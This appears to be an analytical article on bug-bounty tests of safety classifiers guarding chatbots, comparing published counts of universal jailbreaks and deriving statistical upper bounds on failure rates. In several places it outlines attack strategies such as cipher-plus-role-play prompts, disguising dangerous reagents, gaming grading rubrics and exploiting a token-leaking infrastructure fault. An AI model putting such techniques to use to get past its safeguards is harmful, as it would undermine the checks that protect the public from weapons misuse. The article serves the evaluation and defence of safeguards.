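# What jailbreak bounties with few or no successes show about the failure probability of safety classifiers

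## Safety classifiers, bounty programmes and four meanings of failure probability

A safety classifier is a detector that reads exchanges between a user and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and blocks those it scores as harmful. Some classifiers are separate programs, and some use the model's own internal workings. Developers added them because training models to refuse dangerous requests was not enough. Users kept finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. To test the classifiers, developers pay outsiders to break them, and several of these bounty programmes have ended with no winner, or with one or two. That is probably good news for the developer, but how good depends on what "the probability that the classifier fails" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

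### What a classifier does

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, calls its detectors constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers build them. They write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that, for instance, permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and answers, and the researchers train the classifiers on these. In the 2025 system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer as it was generated. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier updated its estimate that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once that estimate crossed a threshold.

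Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately can miss an attack in which the prompt tells the model to refer to dangerous reagents as food flavourings, because the answer looks innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that removed much of this weakness by judging the answer together with its prompt. Because this takes more computing, the final system first runs a lighter check on the model's internal activations and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to that classifier. Anthropic's 2026 post on the biology safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 describes passing blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

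The developer chooses the threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful exchanges through but blocks more harmless ones. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested with bounty participants refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, while the 2026 system refused 0.05 percent. A failure probability therefore applies to a classifier at one setting, and a good result for a strict prototype does not necessarily hold for the looser version that customers use.

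### Single lapses and universal jailbreaks

Any classifier that handles millions of exchanges will miss some, and how much a miss matters depends on how many answers a harmful project needs. Sharma and colleagues consider a non-expert who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. This person needs detailed help with most of a long series of steps and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, so an occasional miss helps them little. A universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on all or nearly all of the dangerous questions in a subject area, would help them a great deal because it in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one.

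A toy model in the same paper breaks a scientific process into sequential steps and assumes the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each, in line with the best bounty participant's record. If partial answers are worthless and the steps are independent, the attacker gets through ten steps about 0.6 percent of the time and through twenty about 0.004 percent. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, and most of the reassurance comes from assuming independence. An attacker whose universal jailbreak worked on step one can expect it to work on step twenty. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, compares a universal jailbreak to a "reusable key" and sets the threshold at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

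A jailbreak's breadth matters less where a single answer can do serious damage. Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity allows a higher rating for a narrow, unreliable technique if it exposes a critical flaw in widely used software. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) likewise say that their argument is hard to sustain when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. Bounties for universal jailbreaks provide little evidence about those cases.

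### How a bounty programme runs

The developer starts with a fixed list of target questions that the guarded model should not answer. Sharma and colleagues used ten and Cunningham and colleagues eight. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 used five, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Participants may try any prompts they like.

A guarded model may give an evasive, vague or wrong answer, so graders need a standard to compare it with. Sharma and colleagues asked a version of the model without safeguards the target questions and made a rubric for each question from the key facts in its answers. A language model then scored the answers participants obtained against the rubric, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. Cunningham and colleagues kept that threshold and added a category between failure and full success,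 the high-risk vulnerability, for attacks that get more than five of the eight target questions answered at half detail or better.

What counts as a success therefore depends partly on the grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the rubric, by rewording questions to seem harmless or by eliciting very long answers. They also concluded that many high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggested.

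Payment usually rises with the number of questions answered, and some programmes pay extra for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. By July 2026 OpenAI (2026) had raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants whom OpenAI accepts into the programme sign a non-disclosure agreement.

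Other programmes are open to anyone. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that accompanies the paper, describes a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each a question. Four participants cleared every level, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks universal and a second borderline. The post lists two ways the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could learn this only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have patched them.

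### The number a risk analyst needs

Risk analysts commonly define risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a work on testing AI systems, uses this definition but adds that the probability applies only to a specified environment. If a train's detector spots people on the track with 99.9999 percent sensitivity, that figure covers only people in the environment that the designers expected. A safety classifier's environment consists largely of attackers who, unlike people on a railway line, search for its blind spots.

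Safety engineers express the strength of a barrier as its probability of failure on demand. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, defines this as the probability that the barrier fails given that it is needed. The condition matters for chatbots because nearly all their traffic is harmless, so dividing failures by all traffic would give a tiny number whether or not the barrier worked.

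The less often a barrier fails on demand, the more it reduces risk. Suppose a hundred attempts a year would succeed without a barrier. A barrier that fails one time in ten would let through ten a year, while one that fails one time in a thousand would let through an average of one a decade. An analyst who knows only that "the classifier is robust" cannot tell which rate to expect.

The failure probabilities of several barriers in a row can be multiplied only if the barriers fail independently. If a prompt classifier and an answer classifier each miss one attack in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If, in addition, one attack in a thousand uses a cipher that neither can read, about eleven in 10,000 get past both, nearly all because of this shared weakness.

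All of this depends on what counts as one demand. On the railway, a demand is a person on the track. Clymer and colleagues count each misuse attempt as one demand, and define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The novice might send thousands of prompts in that time, so a classifier's failure probability per prompt can differ from its failure probability per attempt by many orders of magnitude.

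### Four quantities under one name

A hypothetical system shows how the four meanings of failure probability differ. Its classifier's only weakness is that combining a certain cipher with a certain role-play makes the answer to any question look harmless. Attackers who don't know this trick find it by chance once in a million prompts. A campaign is a sustained effort by one attacker or team, from first probe to success or giving up. In this example, attackers send 100 prompts an hour, close to the pace in Cunningham and colleagues' last test, and each keeps going for 100 hours. Attackers worldwide mount a thousand campaigns a year.

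| Failure probability | One trial | Value in the invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | One prompt from an attacker who does not know the trick | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per hour of effort | 100 prompts | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Per campaign | 100 hours | About 1 in 100 |
| That a findable universal jailbreak exists | The system as a whole, facing a year of attacks | Above 99.99 percent |

Every row describes the same classifier. Its developer could truthfully advertise a failure rate of one in a million per prompt, yet someone would almost certainly find a universal jailbreak within the year, because a thousand campaigns would send ten million prompts and produce about ten discoveries. If the developer ran a bounty on this system with fifty participants who each worked for 100 hours, it would end without a winner about 60 percent of the time.

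The probability in the bottom row measures the analyst's uncertainty, because a system either contains a universal jailbreak or does not. The other rows cover prompts, hours and campaigns, which repeat, so an observer can count how often they succeed. "Findable" also needs a stated amount of search effort, because a jailbreak that no attacker would find in a century poses little danger. The bottom row assumes one year of the world's effort. For a single campaign, the probability would fall to one in a hundred.

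The per-prompt failure probability also changes once somebody finds a jailbreak. For anyone who has learned the method, the chance that the next prompt works is close to one. Clymer and colleagues note that, in deployment, people with no harmful aims may find a universal jailbreak and share it, which sharply raises the risk from everyone else. Attack campaigns that seemed independent beforehand then succeed together.

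A second hypothetical classifier also lets through one attacking prompt in a million, but each success is a fluke of wording that does not help with the next question. A project that needs thirty answers would take about thirty million prompts, or three thousand campaigns of ten thousand prompts each. This system has no universal jailbreak, and it is far safer than the first against a project with many steps. Counting successful prompts would not distinguish the two classifiers, which is a reason for bounties to require many answers from one strategy.

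The calculations above work because the hypothetical attackers guess blindly, with a constant success rate. Real attackers learn from failed prompts, copy each other and differ widely in skill, so multiplication alone is not enough to convert a per-prompt success rate into the probability that a campaign succeeds.

Published tests report a mixture of these quantities. Cunningham and colleagues rely chiefly on a discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand prompts, because the systems they compared had faced different amounts of effort. They also report how many hours discoveries took and whether any attack answered all eight questions. They leave out participants whose prompts the classifiers refused 5 percent of the time or less, because these people may have been using the access for something else. Counting their prompts would have lowered the discovery rate without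 making the classifier any stronger. FAR.AI reports the cost of the search in dollars, which is a measure per unit of effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, separates ease of discovery from severity in its draft rating scheme, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports.

Anthropic's open challenge supplied all four denominators: more than 300,000 chat interactions, about 3,700 hours of work, 339 participants and one system. It produced one clearly universal jailbreak, which was enough to show that the system had a findable one. If nobody had succeeded, the interactions, hours and participants would each have given some upper limit on a failure probability, but whether a findable universal jailbreak existed would have remained unknown. Which of the four probabilities can a result of zero or one success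 bound, and how tightly?

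## What the programmes found, from the 2024 bounty to 2026

Any limit on a failure probability depends on the number of successful attacks and the number of trials. Anthropic has published both counts for six tests of its classifiers since 2024. It has not published the number of successes for its standing bounty programme, and OpenAI does not appear to have published results for any of its biology bounties. Comparing the published counts takes care because the programmes defined success differently and Anthropic changed the rules between tests.

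### The invited bounty of 2024

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, which manages bounty programmes for other firms. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing people with spare time, experience in attacking language models and, in its view, sound ethical judgement. The group included university professors, professional testers and keen beginners. Sharma and colleagues explained the system's design to them and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the participants had about two months to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten.

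Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of the 405 people invited as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked at least three. Someone could meet that threshold in a quarter of an hour. The other 222 people provide almost no evidence about the classifier, and counting them would make the test look more than twice as large as it was.

The researchers estimated participants' hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into fixed-length time slots and credited a participant with the whole slot if they used the system at any point during it. They also paid active participants $50 each time they reported how long they had worked, regardless of the answer, and used the reports to calibrate the estimate. The total came to 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's publicity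 corresponds to the low end of that interval. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may overstate their own hours, which would make the estimate too high.

Participants submitted 113 reports of jailbreaks, and none answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The researchers also pooled each participant's reports, because an attacker can combine methods. On the stricter standard, the best participant's pooled reports answered six questions.

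The same paper contains something close to a per-prompt failure probability. The researchers ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts against several versions of the model and counted the answers that reached half detail. A model with no safeguards gave such answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14 percent, and the model with both classifiers to 0.5 percent. The first figure is low, probably because participants had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unguarded model often had nothing harmful to give. The 0.5 percent therefore understates how often the classifiers fail on harmful requests. They let through roughly one in thirty of the prompts that would have worked on the safety-trained model, a figure closer to the probability of failure on demand.

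All these figures come from a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Anthropic later built a version that refused 1.74 percent and blocked even more of the replayed prompts. But the bounty participants never attacked that version, and Sharma and colleagues say the comparison may not be fully representative.

### The deployment fault

One report in the 2024 bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after each flag. They attributed the apparent jailbreak to this error and left the count of universal jailbreaks at zero.

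That is the right count for judging the classifier, but probably the wrong one for estimating how often the guarded service fails, since an attacker does not care which component failed. Anthropic now seems to agree. In May 2025, its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, and stated that the company treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. Under that rule, the 2024 bounty had one apparent success. Cunningham and colleagues encountered the problem again in later testing and concluded that infrastructure bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers are perfect.

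A far larger fault of this kind went unnoticed while the bounties were running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted, had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. No bounty participant could have found the gap, because participants attack the model through the access that the developer gives them, and a bounty result covers only that route.

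### The open challenge of February 2025

Anthropic opened its next test to everyone, from 3 to 10 February 2025. The guarded model was again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants worked through eight questions in order. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day.

The published count of 339 participants, who put in about 3,700 hours, includes only people who got past the first question, according to Anthropic's safeguards report. Four of the 339 finished, which is a success rate among people who had already beaten the classifiers once. The rate among everyone who tried, including those who failed the first question, was lower.

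Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days four participants did, counting a team of two as one. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to feed in parts of the last answer and substantially rework the method for some other questions. The other two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic decided that their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The contest therefore had four successes if every complete set of answers counts, but only one or two if the method had to be reusable.

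According to the safeguards report, each finisher needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, or about seven hours a day over the week. Those who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

### Four systems under the same scheme

The January 2026 paper on the newer classifiers is the most useful source of counts because Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on four systems. They tested all four with eight questions on the same subjects as those in the 2024 bounty.

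The first was a "last-generation" system, built on the 2025 design with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Participants sent it 695,000 prompts and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, or one per 53,000 prompts. Four of the 13 produced answers to all eight questions at half detail, and their finders reported an average of 27 hours' work.

The second system used the exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with its prompt. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 prompts, or one per 113,000. One of them produced answers to all eight questions at half detail, and its finder reported spending 100 hours on it.

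The third, a two-stage version that uses less compute, yielded five in 569,000, almost exactly the same rate, and the average discovery took 33 hours. Cunningham and colleagues word this result differently, saying that no jailbreak answered every question in detail "similar" to an unguarded model's. They do not say how many answered every question in half that detail. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system.

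The last, production-grade system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 prompts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and its finder took 30 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions at half detail.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. They may be right, but the evidence for ranking it above the two systems before it is weak. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced 1.7 discoveries on average, so finding only one is weak evidence of a lower rate. They also point out that the quickest discovery took longer on the production system than on any other. But that system had only one discovery, so its quickest time is also its average, whereas the quickest of 13 discoveries is bound to be faster than their average.

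The tests also changed before the third system, when Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their scoring rubrics, to practise on. It also clarified its definition of a universal jailbreak, asked participants to document how they had developed their attacks, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the practice questions improved the quality of submissions. If participants became more efficient, equal discovery rates before and after the change would mean that the third system was somewhat stronger than the second, but if the new questions were harder, equal rates would mean that it was weaker. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the next two guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference affected their comparison of the first two systems,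 because earlier work found that the classifier matters more than the model behind it.

### One universal jailbreak or none

In a 2026 post about these newer classifiers, Anthropic says that "one universal jailbreak was found" in a bug bounty it ran for the first generation. Sharma and colleagues, writing about the first generation in 2025, describe a bounty in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

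The two accounts almost certainly concern different events. The open challenge of February 2025 produced one universal jailbreak. It began as the paper came out and offered prizes through HackerOne, so "bug bounty" is a loose but fair name for it. The other figures in the post support this reading. The post reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent while using 23.7 percent more computing. Those figures are for the revised classifiers that Anthropic built after the invited bounty, not for the much stricter prototype that the 183 active participants attacked. The "one" could instead refer to the report that exploited the deployment fault, but Anthropic had already said that this was not a failure of the classifier.

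Cunningham and colleagues report four jailbreaks that answered every question at half detail on their own build of the first-generation design. Three tests of the same basic design therefore gave counts of zero, one and four. These counts do not contradict each other, because the builds, refusal rates, questions and amounts of effort all differed, but the 2024 result alone would have given too optimistic a picture of later results.

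### Anthropic's standing programme

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced another invitation-only programme on HackerOne, to test classifiers it had not yet released. Participants attacked the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The first two systems in the 2026 paper used these models, and HackerOne supported that testing too. The 13 vulnerabilities found in the first system and the two found in the second therefore probably came at least partly from these programmes, though Anthropic has not said so.

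Since then the programme has run continuously. Under the current terms, set out in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants attack a free copy of the latest model with its live classifiers and can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks that reveal detailed answers to a range of biological questions, and has sole discretion over which reports qualify.

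In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said that the programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, working on eight biological questions. The company had learned of jailbreaks through the bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation, and said that fairly extensive testing had found only "a limited number" of universal jailbreaks. The published version, which Anthropic partly redacted, does not give that number or say how many prompts or hours of testing it came from. The safeguards report of May 2025 also gives no count, mentioning only "several" methods from the bounty and other testing.

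This is frustrating because the standing programme may well be the largest. A hundred people a month for nine months is 900 person-months, although many of those may have involved only a few prompts. An analyst cannot compute a discovery rate, because the number of discoveries is given only as "a limited number" and the amount of effort is unpublished.

In 2026, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It invited submissions alongside its draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It does not appear to have published a count for that programme either.

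### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run three biology bounties for named models and has now started a permanent one. For its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), it invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. Testing began on 29 July 2025. To win, a researcher had to find one prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions from a fresh conversation.

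OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and began testing on 16 September 2025. It added the condition that the prompt succeed without triggering moderation. The next programme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened for applications on 23 April 2026. It had five questions and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. In July OpenAI announced that testing of GPT-5.5 would end on the 27th and that the bounty would continue as a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6.

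None of these announcements includes a result, and OpenAI does not appear to have since published the number of participants, hours or prompts, or whether anyone won. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a different kind of testing, an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours. That figure measures how hard the company looked, but it cannot be converted into a number of participants or campaigns.

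OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that nobody won its bounty. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers prompts, answers and findings, so a winner could not announce the win. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and its risk report shows that people had been finding jailbreaks in the standing programme for months while the public heard nothing.

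Even if OpenAI confirmed that its bounty had no successes, this would be weaker evidence of a low failure probability than the same result from Anthropic, other things being equal. Anthropic looks for a strategy, which the attacker may adapt somewhat from question to question. OpenAI's main prize requires a single prompt that works on every question in a fresh chat, and for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 the prompt also had to avoid triggering the moderation system. An attacker whose method needed slight rewording for each question could do a great deal of harm without winning that prize.

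### The counts together

The table lists Anthropic's programmes first and then OpenAI's. It has no participant numbers for the four systems in the 2026 paper because Cunningham and colleagues count prompts instead.

| Programme | Guarded model | Questions | Participants | Effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited bounty, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prototype classifiers | 10 | 183 active of 405 invited | About 4,720 hours | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
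| Anthropic, open challenge, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chemical-weapons classifiers | 8 | 339 who passed question one | Over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | 4 full passes, of which 1 universal and 1 borderline |
| Anthropic, last-generation system | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8 | Not given | 695,000 prompts | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, 4 universal at half detail |
| Anthropic, exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 8 | Not given | 226,000 prompts | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities, 1 universal at half detail |
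| Anthropic, two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 8, four of them new | Not given | 569,000 prompts | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities, none universal at similar detail |
| Anthropic, production-grade system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | Not given | 198,000 prompts, about 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk vulnerability, none universal at half detail |
| Anthropic, standing programme since May 2025 | Latest model | 8 | Over 100 active a month | Not given | Jailbreaks found, number not given |
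| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, from July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | Not given | Not given | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | Not given | Not given | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | 5 | Not given | Not given | None |
| OpenAI, standing programme since July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onwards | Not given | Not given | Not given | None |

### How the grading decides the verdict

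Nobody won the 2024 bounty in large part because a jailbreak had to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues found that, of the 113 reports, more than 30 answered the easiest question at half detail but only four answered the hardest. At most four reports could therefore have won, however well the others did on the remaining nine questions. If the researchers had left out the hardest question, someone might have won. They sensibly conclude that a developer should pick questions that a real attacker would need answered.

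The 2024 bounty had no successes under its own rule, but it had nine under the slightly looser proportion that Anthropic later adopted. The 2026 paper's high-risk category requires more than five of eight questions at half detail, which is more than 62.5 percent, and nine reports in the 2024 bounty answered at least seven of ten. Some of the nine may have come from the same person or relied on the same trick, and Sharma and colleagues thought that many high-scoring answers owed their scores to weaknesses in the rubric. But an analyst who compares the 2024 prototype with the 2026 production system has to use the same rule for both.

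The required level of detail also matters, and it varied between questions. The standard was half the detail of an unguarded model, but the pass mark had to be a whole number of rubric points, so the percentage required was not always half. The safeguards report lists the marks for the open challenge. On the sixth question, a participant needed 4 points where the unguarded model averaged 9.6, or 42 percent. On the second, the pass mark was also 4 but the unguarded model averaged only 4.4, so a participant needed 91 percent of its score. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points on the second question, more than the unguarded model, and between 59 and 75 percent of the unguarded score on the other seven.

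These percentages probably understate what the jailbreaks could do, because participants moved on as soon as they passed and had little reason to push an answer from 60 to 100 percent. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about the invited bounty, and Anthropic later tried to correct for it by paying a bonus for each answer that reached 75 percent. The absence of a universal jailbreak at full detail is therefore a weak finding when the contest paid for half that detail. A count of zero is more informative at the level participants were competing to reach.

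Plain grader errors had a smaller effect. The grader in the open challenge was a version of Claude, and Anthropic found that it refused to grade about 1 percent of all submissions and 10 percent of those for the fourth question. Most people ran it again. Anthropic estimates that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 percent of all submissions. The errors could have changed the number of finishers only through two participants who had passed seven questions and failed the eighth. Anthropic graded their submissions again, and the number stayed at four.

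Anthropic has also directly tested, at least once, whether a passing answer would help anyone make a weapon. In a trial described in the safeguards report, it asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, a second had an unguarded model, and a third had the guarded model and a tool that applied a working jailbreak from an expert. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

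This is some reassurance that a jailbreak can defeat the classifier and still leave the attacker with a badly weakened model. But the trial had only eight people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would weaken the model as much. Cunningham and colleagues found that two other attacks reduced the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent and 49 percent, and they expect attackers to find methods that reduce it less.

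## Upper bounds from zero or few successes

Nobody won Anthropic's invited bounty of 2024, in which 183 people were active. This gives an estimated success rate of zero, which is hard to believe, since the 184th person might have won. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made a similar point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminding surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of operations that a complication they have not yet seen can still happen.

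The usual margin of error isn't useful when a bounty has no successes, because the standard formula gives a margin of zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) makes the same point about clinical studies. An analyst can instead calculate an upper confidence bound, the largest failure probability compatible with the result.

### The rule of three

Suppose every participant has the same chance p of winning, and one person's result has no effect on another's. Each participant fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 10 percent, 183 people would all fail about four times in a billion, so the clean result of 2024 rules that rate out. At lower values of p a clean result is less surprising. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which its probability reaches 5 percent:

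(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this rule of three in the 1983 medical paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 trials. With ten trials, it gives an upper bound of 30 percent, compared with 26 percent from the exact equation.

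For 183 participants, both the rule and the exact equation give an upper bound of about 1.6 percent, or one participant in 62. At that rate, a bounty of this size would still have a 5 percent chance of ending without a winner. Using all 405 people Anthropic invited would wrongly lower the bound to 0.74 percent, because most of them hardly tried.

The upper bound also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end. After zero successes, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the interval therefore has 97.5 percent confidence. For 183 participants, an analyst could correctly report 2.0 percent from this interval or 1.6 percent from a one-sided 95 percent bound.

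### One success or several

The same reasoning works for any number of successes. After k successes in n trials, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer successes is 5 percent. For one success that means adding the chance of no winner to the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For larger k, the left side has one term for each number of winners i from 0 to k. Each term is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. The solution is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which a spreadsheet can compute as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When p is small, the bound is approximately 3.00/n after no successes, 4.74/n after one, 6.30/n after two and 9.15/n after four.

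Going from no winner to one therefore raises the bound by only 58 percent, so a small test with no successes can give a higher bound than a larger test with one. Anthropic's open challenge had one clearly universal jailbreak among 339 participants, which gives a bound of about 1.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the bounty that nobody won. This doesn't show that the bounty's classifier was weaker, because the contests had different classifiers, questions and participants.

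How the developer counts successes usually matters more. In the open challenge, counting the borderline jailbreak as universal too raises the bound to 1.8 percent, and counting all four people who cleared every question raises it to 2.7 percent. The invited bounty's bound is even more sensitive, rising from 1.6 to 2.6 percent if the apparent universal jailbreak that exploited the deployment fault counts. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. If nine different people had sent them, a rule that accepted them would give a success rate of 4.9 percent and a bound of 8.4 percent.

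*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the meaning of a published rate can depend on what is counted. The document describing Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, reported that four of 328 test prompts had produced an answer worse than a fixed refusal. The exact two-sided interval for that rate is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and published only the number of prompts with a bad answer. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure probability for a single answer, which is what a user receives. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts of both failures and trials.

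### Bounds per hour of effort

When a bounty reports effort in hours instead of separate attempts, the bound needs a slightly different model. Suppose that participants discover jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The number found in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding none is e^(−rT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on r of 2.996/T after zero successes. After one success, the equation is e^(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05, and the upper bound is 4.744/T.

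Participants in the invited bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper bound of one per roughly 1,580 hours. Sharma and colleagues reported an interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours for that estimate, and the bound would be one per 1,080 hours at the low end and one per 2,480 at the high end.

With about 26 hours per active participant, a rate of one success per 1,580 hours comes to 1.6 percent per person, the same as the direct calculation. The hourly rate also gives a bound for attackers who work longer, about 6 percent for a 100-hour campaign. This extrapolation assumes that the hundredth hour is as productive as the first, which is doubtful for people who learn as they go.

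Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacking the production-grade system that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2026. The upper bound on the rate of such findings is one per 366 hours, nearly five times the observed rate. Testers found no attack that answered all eight questions at half detail, so the upper bound for those attacks is one per 580 hours. The 2024 prototype's bound for universal jailbreaks is almost three times lower than that because its testers spent almost three times as many hours without finding one, but the prototype also refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

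### Whether the 2026 systems differ

Cunningham and colleagues rank their four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand prompts. The production system has the lowest reported rate, 0.005, but this is based on only one discovery. Its upper bound is 0.024, higher than the rate observed for the system it replaced.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Prompts | Observed rate per thousand prompts | 95 percent upper bound |
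|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The two-stage system has the lowest upper bound, mainly because it faced nearly three times as many prompts as the production system. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can be counterproductive when analysts use them in later decisions. A developer who always deployed the system with the lowest bound would tend to deploy the one it had tested most.

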